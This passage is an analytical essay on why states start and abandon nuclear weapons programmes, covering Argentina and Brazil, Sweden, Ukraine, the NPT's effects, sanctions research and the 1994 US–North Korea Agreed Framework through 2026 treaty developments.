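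The military governments of Argentina and Brazil took the first steps toward ending their nuclear competition, though civilians often get the credit. In 1979 they settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 they signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. In a dissertation on the two countries, Dunlap dates serious diplomatic efforts at nuclear cooperation to nearly a decade before either returned to electoral democracy. Neither country slowed its enrichment or reprocessing work in the meantime. In November 1983, weeks before it gave up power, Argentina's military government announced that it could enrich uranium.

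President Alfonsín then put the Argentine programme under civilian control and cut its budget. Brazil got a civilian president, José Sarney, in 1985. The two presidents issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy that year and later visited each other's enrichment plants. But the secret work in Brazil continued at first under civilian rule. Fuhrmann and Horowitz count Brazil as pursuing nuclear weapons throughout Sarney's five years in office. His successor, Fernando Collor, closed the test site in 1990 and joined Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, in renouncing nuclear explosives.

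In 1991 Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants, and they agreed to let the IAEA inspect everything as well. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

These last steps are the best evidence for Solingen's theory. Menem and Collor were cutting tariffs, selling state companies and seeking foreign credit, and nuclear projects costing billions of dollars were an obvious target for cuts. The theory fits the earlier history less well. Argentina's military government also opened the economy to foreign goods and finance after 1976, while its nuclear programme grew. The navy may have protected the programme from the economy ministry, but if so, control over the armed forces mattered as much as trade policy. Alfonsín was not a strong supporter of free trade, and he cut the budget because he had inherited a debt crisis and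 wanted to rein in the military.

Scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever sought nuclear weapons. Hymans argues that its leaders wanted technological independence and never sought a bomb. The dataset that Fuhrmann and Horowitz use lists no Argentine leader as pursuing one, but Jo and Gartzke count Argentina as having had a weapons programme. If Hymans is right, Argentina gave up its refusal of inspections rather than an effort to build a bomb.

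### Did it matter that neither threatened the other?

Sagan disputes the realist account of Argentina and Brazil, arguing that there was no major reduction in threats in the 1980s. After nearly 150 years without a war between them, they had little more reason to fear each other when they started their programmes than when they stopped.

Argentina and Brazil settled their main quarrel, over dams, just before they began nuclear cooperation. Their mutual inspections suggest that at least one of them had worried about the other's programme. The inspections also helped to satisfy foreign suppliers. Both countries had condemned the NPT as discriminatory, and they could accept a neighbour's inspectors more easily than a treaty written by the nuclear powers.

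Argentina and Brazil probably found it so easy to stop because neither faced a serious threat. No general could argue convincingly that Menem or Collor was leaving the country defenceless. India and Pakistan also had elected governments at the time, but they failed to agree on giving up nuclear weapons. Changes at home still determined when Argentina and Brazil reversed course.

### Do some kinds of government seek the bomb more often?

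For years, statistical studies found little difference between democracies and dictatorships in whether they pursued nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, argue that this was because researchers treated all dictatorships alike. In a "personalist" dictatorship, one person controls appointments, the security forces and any ruling party. Such a ruler has few colleagues who can object to the cost of a bomb. He also has an unusual reason to want one, because a strong conventional army might overthrow him, while a nuclear programme puts military power in the hands of scientists.

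Fuhrmann and Horowitz collected data on 1,322 leaders between 1945 and 2000, including whether each had taken part in a rebellion before taking office. They expected former rebels to value independence highly, distrust allies and accept more risk. The table shows how often governments were pursuing nuclear weapons, without adjusting for other differences between them.

| Comparison | Share of years in pursuit | Share for all others |
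|---|---|---|
| Personalist dictatorships, Jo and Gartzke's dates | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| Personalist dictatorships, Singh and Way's updated dates | 7% | 2.1% |
| Former rebels in office, 1980s only | 8.4% | 2.2% |

The figures for dictators partly reflect slow programmes, because they count every year of pursuit, and Libya sought nuclear weapons for more than thirty years without getting them. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated the chance of starting a programme in a given year. In their basic model, it was about 2.5 times as high for personalist dictatorships as for other governments. They had only 15 to 17 starts to analyse, and the probability of seeing such a difference by chance ranged from about 2 to 9 percent across their models. Even if the estimate is right, most personalist dictators never start a programme. If the usual chance were 0.3 percent a year, about 20 percent of personalist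 dictatorships would start one over 30 years, compared with 9 percent of other governments.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz estimate that, with other factors held constant, a leader who was once a rebel has nearly a 25 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with about 4 percent for other leaders. Both figures are higher than the real averages because they describe a leader who has not yet spent any time in office without a programme, so the ratio of about six to one is more informative. Fuhrmann and Horowitz also find the difference when they compare leaders only with others from the same country, which makes it less likely that the difference arises just because former rebels tend to lead troubled countries.

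However, their definition of a rebel is very broad, covering coup leaders, guerrillas, members of wartime resistance movements and nonviolent campaigners for independence. Of the 41 leaders they list as pursuing nuclear weapons, 29 were former rebels, and 14 of those 29 came from France and Yugoslavia, where a whole political generation had lived through the Second World War. India's entries are also awkward, because Shastri, who disliked the bomb, counts as a former rebel who pursued it, while Indira Gandhi, who approved the test, does not count as a former rebel. They report that the result holds when they exclude nonviolent rebels. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015) later advised officials to worry especially about countries ruled by former rebels, while stressing that rebel experience is only one factor.

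The same data give weak support to Solingen's theory. In the main model, countries with more trade relative to the size of their economy were somewhat less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, but the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. It disappeared in the comparison of leaders from the same country, where the effect of opening an economy should appear. Trade relative to the size of the economy is not a very good test of her theory, though, because her argument is about who supports the government. Large countries trade less relative to their size whatever their politics, and a country can trade heavily in oil while its rulers care little about foreign investors.

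Democracy is a slightly stronger predictor here than in earlier studies. In the main model, a country ten points higher on a 21-point democracy scale had less than half the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons, but the difference was not statistically significant in a simpler model. None of these results directly concerns stopping a programme. A personalist dictator who is free to start one can also end it without anyone else's approval, as Libya's Muammar Gaddafi did in 2003.

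### Does a new leader bring a new policy?

In *Why did Iran make a nuclear deal now* (Good Authority, 2015), the political scientist Rupal Mehta counted 36 countries that had started nuclear weapons activities, 27 of which had stopped. She found that in 14 of the 27, a new leader had taken office less than a year before the negotiations that ended the programme. New leaders can abandon a policy without admitting a mistake of their own, and they can take credit for any sanctions relief or aid that follows.

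Leaders change regularly, so some of these 14 countries would have had a new one by chance. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's data contain about five yearly observations for each leader, which means a country gets a new leader roughly every five years. At that rate, five or six of the 27 countries would have had a recent change by chance alone. Fourteen is more than twice that, which suggests a real connection. But some of the countries changed leaders much more often than average. In Italy, one of Mehta's examples, postwar governments lasted about a year, so a new prime minister was not unusual.

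Diplomats cannot rely on a new leader to end a nuclear programme. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's list includes about 25 cases in which a leader handed a running programme to a successor who at least initially continued it. Six of these were in France between 1954 and 1958, as one short-lived government followed another. Brazil's programme passed from Ernesto Geisel to João Figueiredo, then to Sarney, and finally to Collor, who ended it. North Korea's Kim Jong Un inherited an arsenal and expanded it.

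New leaders are also more likely to start programmes. Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that leaders who launch one tend to do so early. Iran's president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani did so in the year he took office, and Gaddafi and Geisel within about a year of taking power. A change of leader therefore seems to make it easier to either start or abandon a programme, and which happens depends on what the new leader wants and who supports him. *Theory of Nuclear Reversal* treats a change of leader as one condition that affects whether foreign inducements lead to reversal.

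It also matters which leader changes. Iran elected Hassan Rouhani president in 2013, and two years later his government agreed to limit its nuclear programme. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, had the final say before and after the election. He was openly pessimistic about the talks but let Rouhani pursue them.

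## Do treaties and norms hold a decision in place?

A new leader can reopen a nuclear decision, but in most countries none has. Dozens of states could build a bomb, and of the roughly 190 that have joined the NPT, only North Korea has left. Many scholars attribute this restraint to a norm, a shared belief about how a respectable state behaves. Others think governments keep their promise not to build a bomb because inspectors might catch them and a great power might punish them. If the second group is right, restraint should weaken when the inspectors or the great powers become weaker.

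### The bomb as a status symbol

Sagan takes his norms model from sociologists who study why organisations come to resemble each other. Very poor countries keep unprofitable national airlines because their leaders believe that a modern state has one. Leaders can seek a bomb or renounce one for the same reason, and the choice that brings respect has changed over time. In the 1960s, a nuclear test brought a state into "the nuclear club". By the 1990s, the latest candidates for that club were North Korea, Iran and Iraq, and governments that wanted respect joined the NPT instead.

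Sagan thinks the nonproliferation norm spread because powerful states backed it, not through its own appeal. The NPT needed the support of the strongest states, which gave it out of self-interest, much as opponents of the slave trade had needed the British navy. The treaty later constrained those states too. In January 1995 the Clinton administration stopped insisting on a right to leave a planned nuclear test ban after ten years, because it feared the demand would endanger the effort to make the NPT permanent.

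France is Sagan's main example of a state that built the bomb for prestige. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France started secret weapons research in December 1954, and the defence ministry paid for work on a prototype in May 1955. Both steps came before the Suez crisis of 1956, which realists cite to explain the French program. In that crisis, American economic pressure and a Soviet nuclear threat forced France to withdraw from Egypt. Britain had to withdraw too, even though it already had nuclear weapons.

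De Gaulle seems to have worried little about a Soviet attack. He was confident during the Berlin crisis of 1958 and the Cuban crisis of 1962 that the Soviet Union would not risk one. When a strategist sent him a book on French nuclear doctrine, he replied that the only important question was "Will France remain France?"

This is good evidence about de Gaulle but weaker evidence about the decision to start, which others had made four years before he took office. He also told Eisenhower that France needed its own weapons for an independent defence, which is partly a security argument. Sagan adds that West Germany, Italy and other European countries faced the same Soviet threat but did not build the bomb. However, West Germany and Italy had joined France's secret project in 1957, and de Gaulle shut them out.

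More than 4,000 nuclear weapons were on Ukraine's territory when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Ukraine had disputes with Russia over Crimea, and public support for keeping the weapons rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993. Yet parliament voted overwhelmingly in November 1994 to join the NPT, and the last warheads left the country by June 1996.

Sagan traces Ukraine's decision to give up its nuclear weapons partly to a declaration of July 1990, in which the Ukrainian parliament promised by 355 votes to 4 not to keep, produce or acquire them. Its members mainly wanted to support Ukraine's claim to independence from Moscow. After the declaration, anyone who wanted to keep the weapons had to argue for breaking a promise, and many hawks asked to keep them only temporarily. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* quotes a senior Ukrainian official who called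 renunciation "a kind of passport to the international community of civilized nations".

The United States also threatened Ukraine with economic consequences and helped pay for dismantling the weapons. Sagan argues that the norm made both more effective. Without the NPT, a Ukraine that kept its weapons would have been grouped with France and China, other countries would have been less willing to join in sanctions, and the American money would have looked like a crude purchase. This is plausible, but it means we can't separate the norm's effect from the money's.

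*A theory of nuclear disarmament* concludes that stigma is necessary for a state to give up its arsenal. That is a lot to infer from South Africa and three former Soviet republics, which all disarmed within a few years of each other. No state disarmed before the NPT came into force in 1970, but only six had nuclear weapons by then, and most had acquired them recently.

### Persuasion, conformity and cost

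Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) distinguishes governments that a norm has persuaded from those that merely conform to it. A persuaded government has come to believe that nuclear weapons are wrong or useless. A conforming government may still see a use for them, but it wants other states' approval or fears their disapproval. Some governments are in neither group and simply calculate that sanctions or the loss of an ally would harm them more than a bomb would help.

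All of these governments sign the same treaty and give similar speeches, so we can learn little about their motives from their public behaviour. But they would react differently if circumstances changed. A government that forgoes nuclear weapons out of self-interest reconsiders when it has less to lose by building them. One that is conforming to other states may reconsider when states it respects acquire them. A government persuaded by the norm against nuclear weapons might keep to its decision in both cases, at least until an election replaces it.

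### Sweden

Sweden was neutral, with no formal ally, and had a capable nuclear industry and a public debate about the bomb. Its defence research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, soon after Hiroshima. The country planned heavy-water reactors, which could run on natural uranium without an enrichment plant and would produce plutonium. In 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons. The armed forces wanted to use them against a Soviet invasion force and the ports it would sail from.

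Sweden's governing Social Democrats were divided. Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first leaned towards the bomb, while his foreign minister, Östen Undén, and the party's women's federation opposed it. Voters were also split, with about 40 percent in favour and 36 percent against in a 1957 poll. Erlander kept his party together by postponing the decision. From the late 1950s his government allowed research on protection against nuclear attack but not on designing a weapon. Scientists could still learn a great deal about weapons, because they had to know how a bomb worked to protect people from it, so the policy was in effect a hedge.

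By the mid-1960s Sweden's armed forces had mostly lost interest in nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme would have competed with new aircraft and other conventional weapons for the same budget. Many officers also assumed that the United States would help if the Soviet Union attacked, and Sweden had quietly prepared to cooperate with NATO countries. The officers were probably right about US help, since a 1960 US National Security Council paper recommended that the United States be ready to assist Sweden as part of a NATO or UN response. The paper also recommended discouraging Sweden from acquiring nuclear weapons.

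Meanwhile, Sweden had become a leading advocate of disarmament. Undén proposed a club of non-nuclear states at the United Nations in 1961, and Alva Myrdal led the Swedish delegation to the Geneva disarmament talks from 1962. Campaigning against nuclear tests abroad while preparing one at home would have been embarrassing. Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968 and ratified it in January 1970.

The NPT cannot explain why Sweden first held back, because Erlander postponed the decision years before serious negotiations on the treaty began in 1965. Party politics, including strong moral objections to the bomb, explains the delay best. Cost and expected American help seem to explain why the delay ended in a refusal, since they persuaded the officers, who had been the bomb's strongest supporters, to give it up. But Swedes could have hoped for American help in 1954 as well, so cost probably did more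 to change the officers' minds.

In Rublee's terms, Undén needed no persuading, the officers weighed advantages and disadvantages, and Erlander conformed to his party at least as much as to world opinion. By joining the treaty, Sweden made a nearly settled policy legally binding. Swedish power companies' choice of light-water reactors in the same years may have done as much to make the policy last, because these reactors run on enriched uranium, which Sweden had to import under peaceful-use conditions.

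### How a treaty can work without changing anyone's values

Two neighbours may both prefer a region without nuclear weapons and still build them out of fear of each other. Suppose each values the possible outcomes as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Neighbour holds back | Neighbour builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **We build** | 7 | 4 |

If p is the chance that the neighbour is secretly building a bomb, holding back is worth 10 × (1 − p) and building is worth 7 × (1 − p) + 4p. A government that acts on these values holds back only if p is below 3/7, or about 43 percent.

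Now suppose inspectors have a 50 percent chance of detecting the neighbour's programme early enough for the government to build its own bomb in time. This raises the average value of holding back against a cheating neighbour from 0 to 2. The government now holds back as long as p is below 60 percent, even though it wants nuclear weapons as much as before. Inspections probably also lower p, because the neighbour knows it might get caught.

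Inspections help less if a government most wants to be the only one with a bomb. Such a government wants to cheat even if it is sure its neighbour won't, so only punishment or the prospect of its neighbour building a bomb too can stop it. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists three things that a treaty's viability may depend on, which are whether a serious violation can be detected, whether it is detected in time, and what response follows.

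Inspectors have a mixed record of detecting secret nuclear work. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret programme that may have been less than a year from a test, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. Until then, the IAEA had mostly checked sites that governments declared. It then began looking for undeclared sites too, and in 1997 introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more access. Even so, the IAEA largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

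Neighbours can also reassure each other through regional treaties. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined the nuclear-weapon-free zone that the Treaty of Tlatelolco set up in 1967. As Asterisk points out, joining such a zone as well as the NPT lets a country signal to its neighbours that they need not start an arms race.

Treaties also create supporters at home. The diplomats who negotiate and review the NPT build careers around it, and operators of nuclear power stations stand to lose foreign fuel and equipment if their government breaks it. This resembles the effect Solingen expects from trade, except that the treaty itself helps create the interest group.

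### Has the NPT reduced proliferation?

Researchers cannot measure the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) simply by comparing members with non-members, because governments that never wanted a bomb had the least reason to stay out. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three kinds of members. Some would have held back without the treaty, some wanted a bomb but gave in to pressure or incentives, and some joined under one set of leaders and regretted it under the next. All of them have good reason to claim that they never wanted a bomb. Of 13 statistical studies, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

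Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances in a particular year. They matched members with non-members that had similar circumstances and a similar estimated likelihood, and compared how often each group sought nuclear weapons. The yearly probability of seeking them was 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members.

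The second figure is about twenty times the rate at which countries in general start programmes, presumably because it includes years when a programme was already under way. A few long programmes outside the treaty could therefore strongly influence it.

Matching only removes differences that researchers can measure. Two countries may have similar rivals, incomes and reactors, while the leader of one privately wants a bomb and refuses to sign the treaty for that reason. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be very strong to reverse their result, but a leader's private intention to build a bomb could be that strong. Good matches are also hard to find for recent decades, when nearly every country except India, Pakistan and Israel has been a member.

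On the other hand, the comparison could miss some of the treaty's effect, because the export controls that developed around it also make a bomb harder to build for countries that never joined. Iraq, Libya and North Korea pursued nuclear weapons after joining, and of the three, only North Korea got them, after it had left. The treaty probably reduced the number of countries seeking nuclear weapons, though by less than a factor of six. This conclusion does not apply to ending existing programmes, which Mattiacci and Jones found less likely under the regime.

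### A cartel of great powers?

Coe and Vaynman (2015) also think that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, but they attribute most of this to American and Soviet enforcement. The two superpowers had learned from France and China that an ally with its own bomb becomes hard to control. But neither wanted to discipline its allies alone, because that was burdensome and the other might take advantage, so they colluded like firms in a cartel.

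The superpowers had the means to coerce only a few states, so they needed most of the others to comply voluntarily. Those states got the treaty's promises on nuclear technology and disarmament, along with some confidence that their rivals would not get the bomb either. On this account, voluntary restraint and coercion depend on each other.

Coe and Vaynman support their theory with the history of the negotiations and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. The superpowers' joint pressure on South Africa over its test site in 1977 fits their theory. The two cooperated so often that other governments complained of "superpower collusion", according to War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*.

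The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China was the superpowers' main motive for colluding. According to Maddux's (2017) summary of his view in *Article Review Forum 68*, the Soviet Union worried more about a West German bomb, and once the superpowers could destroy each other, they also had to find a way to stabilise Europe. His argument bears more on why they colluded than on what effect the collusion had.

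A more serious objection is that the treaty survived the end of the Cold War. France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined in the 1990s, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. But one enforcer may have been enough. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that American dominance after the Soviet collapse let the United States entrench a regime that many states considered unjust. Bell et al. (2023) likewise attribute the success of American nonproliferation policy partly to the country's military, economic and civilian nuclear power.

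If the great powers enforce the regime for their own benefit, we should expect them to make exceptions when enforcement becomes inconvenient. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the Americans still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would now "set that aside for the time being".

### The treaties in 2026

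NPT members met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty and failed to agree on a final document, for the third review conference in a row. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft to a decision. He said an important reason was a sentence in it stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, the United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

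Viet called the failure "disastrous for this regime". It had no legal effect, because the treaty has no end date and its obligations do not depend on a final document.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In nuclear-news' *'Nuclear weapons do not make us safer'* (2026), the president of the UN General Assembly noted that this left the two countries' strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. He was speaking at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession and has 75 parties and 26 further signatories.

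The first review conference of the nuclear ban treaty ended on 4 December with a declaration that rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). The parties also agreed to set up a way to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

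Such events could plausibly influence a nuclear decision. Sagan expects domestic supporters of a bomb to gain arguments when the nuclear powers neglect their promise to disarm. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the whole system, and Coe and Vaynman's theory implies much the same.

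There is little direct evidence that a failed conference or an expired treaty has changed any government's decision. South Korea's President Yoon raised the possibility of building nuclear weapons five months after the NPT conference failed in August 2022, but he was talking about the threat from North Korea. Poland's president called for a nuclear-based strategy in the month New START expired, but the war in neighbouring Ukraine is a likelier reason. We would need records of both governments' private discussions to know whether the treaties mattered at all.

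India provides better evidence that a treaty can affect a decision, though not in the way the treaty's supporters hoped. A treaty that will soon prohibit something gives a government a reason to do it beforehand, and India's scientists pressed for a nuclear test partly because a test ban was near.

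## Can sanctions and rewards make a state stop?

A government that breaks a promise not to build nuclear weapons may lose aid, trade and foreign loans, and one that agrees to stop can sometimes get paid for it. In the inequality introduced earlier, a government continues its programme while pB − C − sL > H. Penalties raise the expected punishment, sL, and rewards raise H, the value of the best alternative. In the first row of the earlier example, continuing was worth 25 and the alternative 20, so either an extra expected penalty or a reward of more than 5 would have ended the programme.

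Sanctions can also hinder work on the weapons programme. Jacob (2023), in a dissertation on Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, distinguishes sanctions that limit a programme's resources from those that affect the motives behind it. A ban on selling centrifuge parts may only delay a bomb, but that gives the government more time to change its mind.

A successful threat uses few of the sender's resources, because the sender never has to carry it out. A successful reward may cost money every year for decades, and it may encourage other governments to start programmes in the hope of being rewarded for giving them up. But a threat must also come with a promise not to punish a government that complies. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, notes that sanctions deter only if a government believes it can avoid them by holding back. It quotes Richard Nephew, a former American sanctions official, on targets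 who conclude that "there is almost nothing that they can do" to satisfy the other side. Such targets have little reason to change course, even when the sanctions are severe.

### Sanctions that never have to be imposed

Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions mostly work before a programme begins. In the late 1970s, new American laws made credible the threat to cut off economic and military support to countries seeking nuclear weapons. Countries that depended heavily on the United States therefore no longer started nuclear programmes. Those that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, and sanctions on them usually failed. Miller tested this argument using data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and a new dataset of American sanctions.

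His later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), counts 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a running programme, and they succeeded in three. In *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), by Saunders, Coe and colleagues, Matthew Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions by these cases to judging a speed limit by the drivers who get fined, which leaves out those who slowed down because they expected a fine. The invented figures below show how much such an omission can change the result.

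| | Dependent on the United States | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Would start a programme if there were no sanctions | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Start one despite the threat | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Stop after the United States imposes sanctions | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In this hypothetical example, imposed sanctions succeed in one of seven cases, or 14 percent, the same rate Miller found in real cases. Yet only six programmes continue, where there would otherwise have been 17. Ten of the eleven successes are in countries that were never sanctioned, so a study of only the seven sanctioned countries would miss them.

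On this theory, imposed sanctions work when a government has miscalculated. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the American laws existed and did not expect the pressure that later stopped them. Iraq, and for a time Iran, may have expected American sanctions but not the much broader sanctions that many countries imposed together.

The history fits the theory fairly well. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. Jo and Gartzke's data show four later starts, all between 1981 and 1984, in Romania, Yugoslavia, North Korea and Iran, none of which was an American ally. Brazil fits less well, because the same data show it starting in 1978, after the first of the laws.

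The NPT also came into force in 1970, and a group of exporting countries began to restrict nuclear sales in the mid-1970s. Miller finds the same pattern after accounting for which countries had joined the treaty. Fuhrmann replies that the treaty may have changed the rules for everyone, members or not, and that this effect is hard to separate statistically from that of an American law passed a few years later. New weapons programs may also have become rare because, by 1980, most governments with a strong reason to want a bomb had already tried to get one. That would not explain why countries dependent on the United States in particular stopped starting them.

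### Combining rewards with penalties

Miller also argues that rewards work less well than sanctions. In Saunders and colleagues' roundtable, Andrew Coe doubts this on theoretical grounds, because rewards, like sanctions, make stopping more attractive relative to continuing. He thinks rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them whether or not they stopped.

Rupal Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) argues that governments are most likely to stop when they face a threat of sanctions and also get an offer that helps their leaders save face, according to a summary carried by the bookseller Mighty Ape. The combination works best if military force remains possible. The offer lets a leader present the retreat as a gain. The threat of sanctions makes refusal expensive, and the threat of force makes it risky to accept the sanctions and keep building.

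Mehta combines statistics with case studies. Her 2015 count fits this argument, since 27 of 36 countries stopped and about half of those had a new leader.

However, the 27 are not all successes for diplomacy. A list that long probably includes countries like Sweden, which gave up for reasons of its own. Thirty-six countries are also too few to show reliably how much sanctions, offers and fear of attack each contribute, because dividing them by all three factors leaves only four or five countries in each of eight groups. The United States is also more likely to threaten force against governments that have already refused everything else, which would make threats look less effective than they are.

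### Why the bargain has to last

If a government dismantles its reactors in return for oil and trade, the other side then has less reason to keep its side of the deal. A government that foresees this may refuse a deal that would leave both sides better off if both kept to it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

The value of a deal depends on how long a government expects it to last. Suppose a government values its nuclear programme at 60 and is offered 10 a year to give it up, for as long as the deal lasts. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that the other side abandons the deal, the government can expect ten payments on average, worth 100, and should accept. If the chance is 25 percent, it can expect only four payments, worth 40, and should refuse. The other side could then offer more than 15 a year, but a larger promise may be harder to believe, because its next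 president would save more by breaking it.

The side that pays has the opposite fear, that the government will take the oil and continue its weapons program in secret. Negotiators address both fears by dividing the bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other stops. Inspections help the side that pays, but the other government has no similar way to check what the American Congress will do later. Bell et al. argue that agreement between the American political parties used to make the country's promises credible over the long term. That agreement has weakened, and in 2018 President Trump left the nuclear deal that his predecessor had made with Iran.

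### The Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but by the early 1990s inspectors suspected it was hiding plutonium. In spring 1994 it unloaded the fuel from a small reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs, and the United States considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and helped restart negotiations.

The result was the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), as the agency titled the text it circulated to its members. North Korea would give up its graphite-moderated reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium. It would get two light-water reactors for electricity, which are harder to use for weapons. The main steps were these:

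| When | United States and its partners | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Within a month | | Freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant, with inspectors present |
| Within three months | Begin to deliver heavy fuel oil | |
| Until the first new reactor is ready | Supply 500,000 tons of oil a year | Maintain the freeze and leave the spent fuel unprocessed |
| When much of the new plant is built | Deliver the key nuclear parts | First allow the IAEA to check its whole nuclear history |
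| At completion, with 2003 as the target | Hand over both reactors | Finish dismantling the old ones |

The two countries also agreed to reduce barriers to trade, open offices in each other's capitals and later exchange ambassadors. The United States was to give formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons.

This was a sensible response to the commitment problem. North Korea kept its old reactors, and could restart them, until the new ones were finished. The United States did not have to hand over the most important reactor parts until inspectors had done their work. The drawback was that each side would get most of what it wanted only at the end, years after the governments that signed were likely to be gone.

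### What each side delivered

North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years under an agreement that later collapsed. The freeze also covered two unfinished reactors with a combined electrical capacity about fifty times that of the working one. North Korea never completed either, so the agreement prevented a much larger plutonium programme.

The United States, Japan and South Korea set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in 1995 to supply the oil and the reactors. By the end of July 1999 it had delivered 1.9 million tons of oil, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by GAO, which audits for the US Congress. NTI's schedule of 150,000 tons by October 1995 and 500,000 a year afterwards implies about 2 million tons by that date, so deliveries were close to what the United States had promised. GAO cites an estimate that 500,000 tons covered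 45 percent of North Korea's heavy fuel oil needs in 1996. North Korea reportedly sold some of the oil abroad, which the agreement did not allow.

KEDO struggled to pay for the oil. Republicans won control of Congress weeks after the signing, and many disliked the agreement, which was not a treaty and had never gone to the Senate. KEDO borrowed more than a third of the first $120 million it spent on oil, according to the Arms Control Association. The yearly cost rose from about $30 million in 1995 to more than $100 million.

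The reactors fell far behind schedule, and KEDO broke ground only in August 1997. North Korea caused some of the delay. In 1996, for instance, one of its submarines ran aground off South Korea while returning to collect agents it had landed there. In June 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported a general estimate that the reactors would not be finished until well after 2010. KEDO's own target was 2007, according to PBS NewsHour's *International Consortium Suspends North Korea Nuclear Power Project* (2003), and the project was to cost $4.6 billion. The political promises also fell behind. The United States relaxed some trade restrictions in 2000, but the two countries never opened the offices.

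### The collapse

In January 2002 President George W. Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil". That October American officials confronted the North Koreans with evidence of a secret uranium enrichment programme. In November KEDO decided to stop oil deliveries, starting in December. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December, announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and restarted Yongbyon. It said the withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993.

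By then the American government had little wish to save the agreement. The Congressional Research Service (2003) put ending it first in a list of the main elements of Bush's policy. According to Brookings (2006), the State Department saw "no future for the light water reactor project" in January 2004. South Korea resisted ending the project, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project*, and KEDO did not formally end it until May 2006.

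China, Japan, Russia and South Korea joined the United States and North Korea in the six-party talks. In September 2005 North Korea agreed in principle to give up all its nuclear weapons. That month the US Treasury took action against a bank in Macau that held about $25 million of North Korean money, and the talks stalled. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

A year after North Korea's October 2006 nuclear test, the United States was sending the country oil again, this time in return for disabling the nuclear facilities at Yongbyon. Manyin and Nikitin (2008) report that American aid to North Korea fell to zero in fiscal year 2006, which ended nine days before the test, and resumed the next fiscal year. North Korea's leaders could easily have concluded that the bomb brought the aid back. The new agreement broke down over inspections at the end of 2008, and North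 Korea tested again in May 2009.

### Cheating, late delivery or distrust?

The simplest explanation is that North Korea cheated. The 1994 agreement does not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to implement an earlier declaration in which it and South Korea both renounced enrichment. Most accounts date the enrichment effort to the late 1990s, when the oil was arriving more or less as promised, so missed oil deliveries cannot have been the reason.

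North Korea's defenders justify its uranium enrichment by citing the delayed reactors and the lack of normal relations with the United States. By the late 1990s, North Korea could see that the reactors would be years late and that Congress might stop paying at any time. But the agreement set 2003 only as a target for completing the reactors, and it did not say that late construction would free North Korea to enrich uranium.

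Distrust seems to me the wrong word for a private suspicion here, because both governments acted on it.

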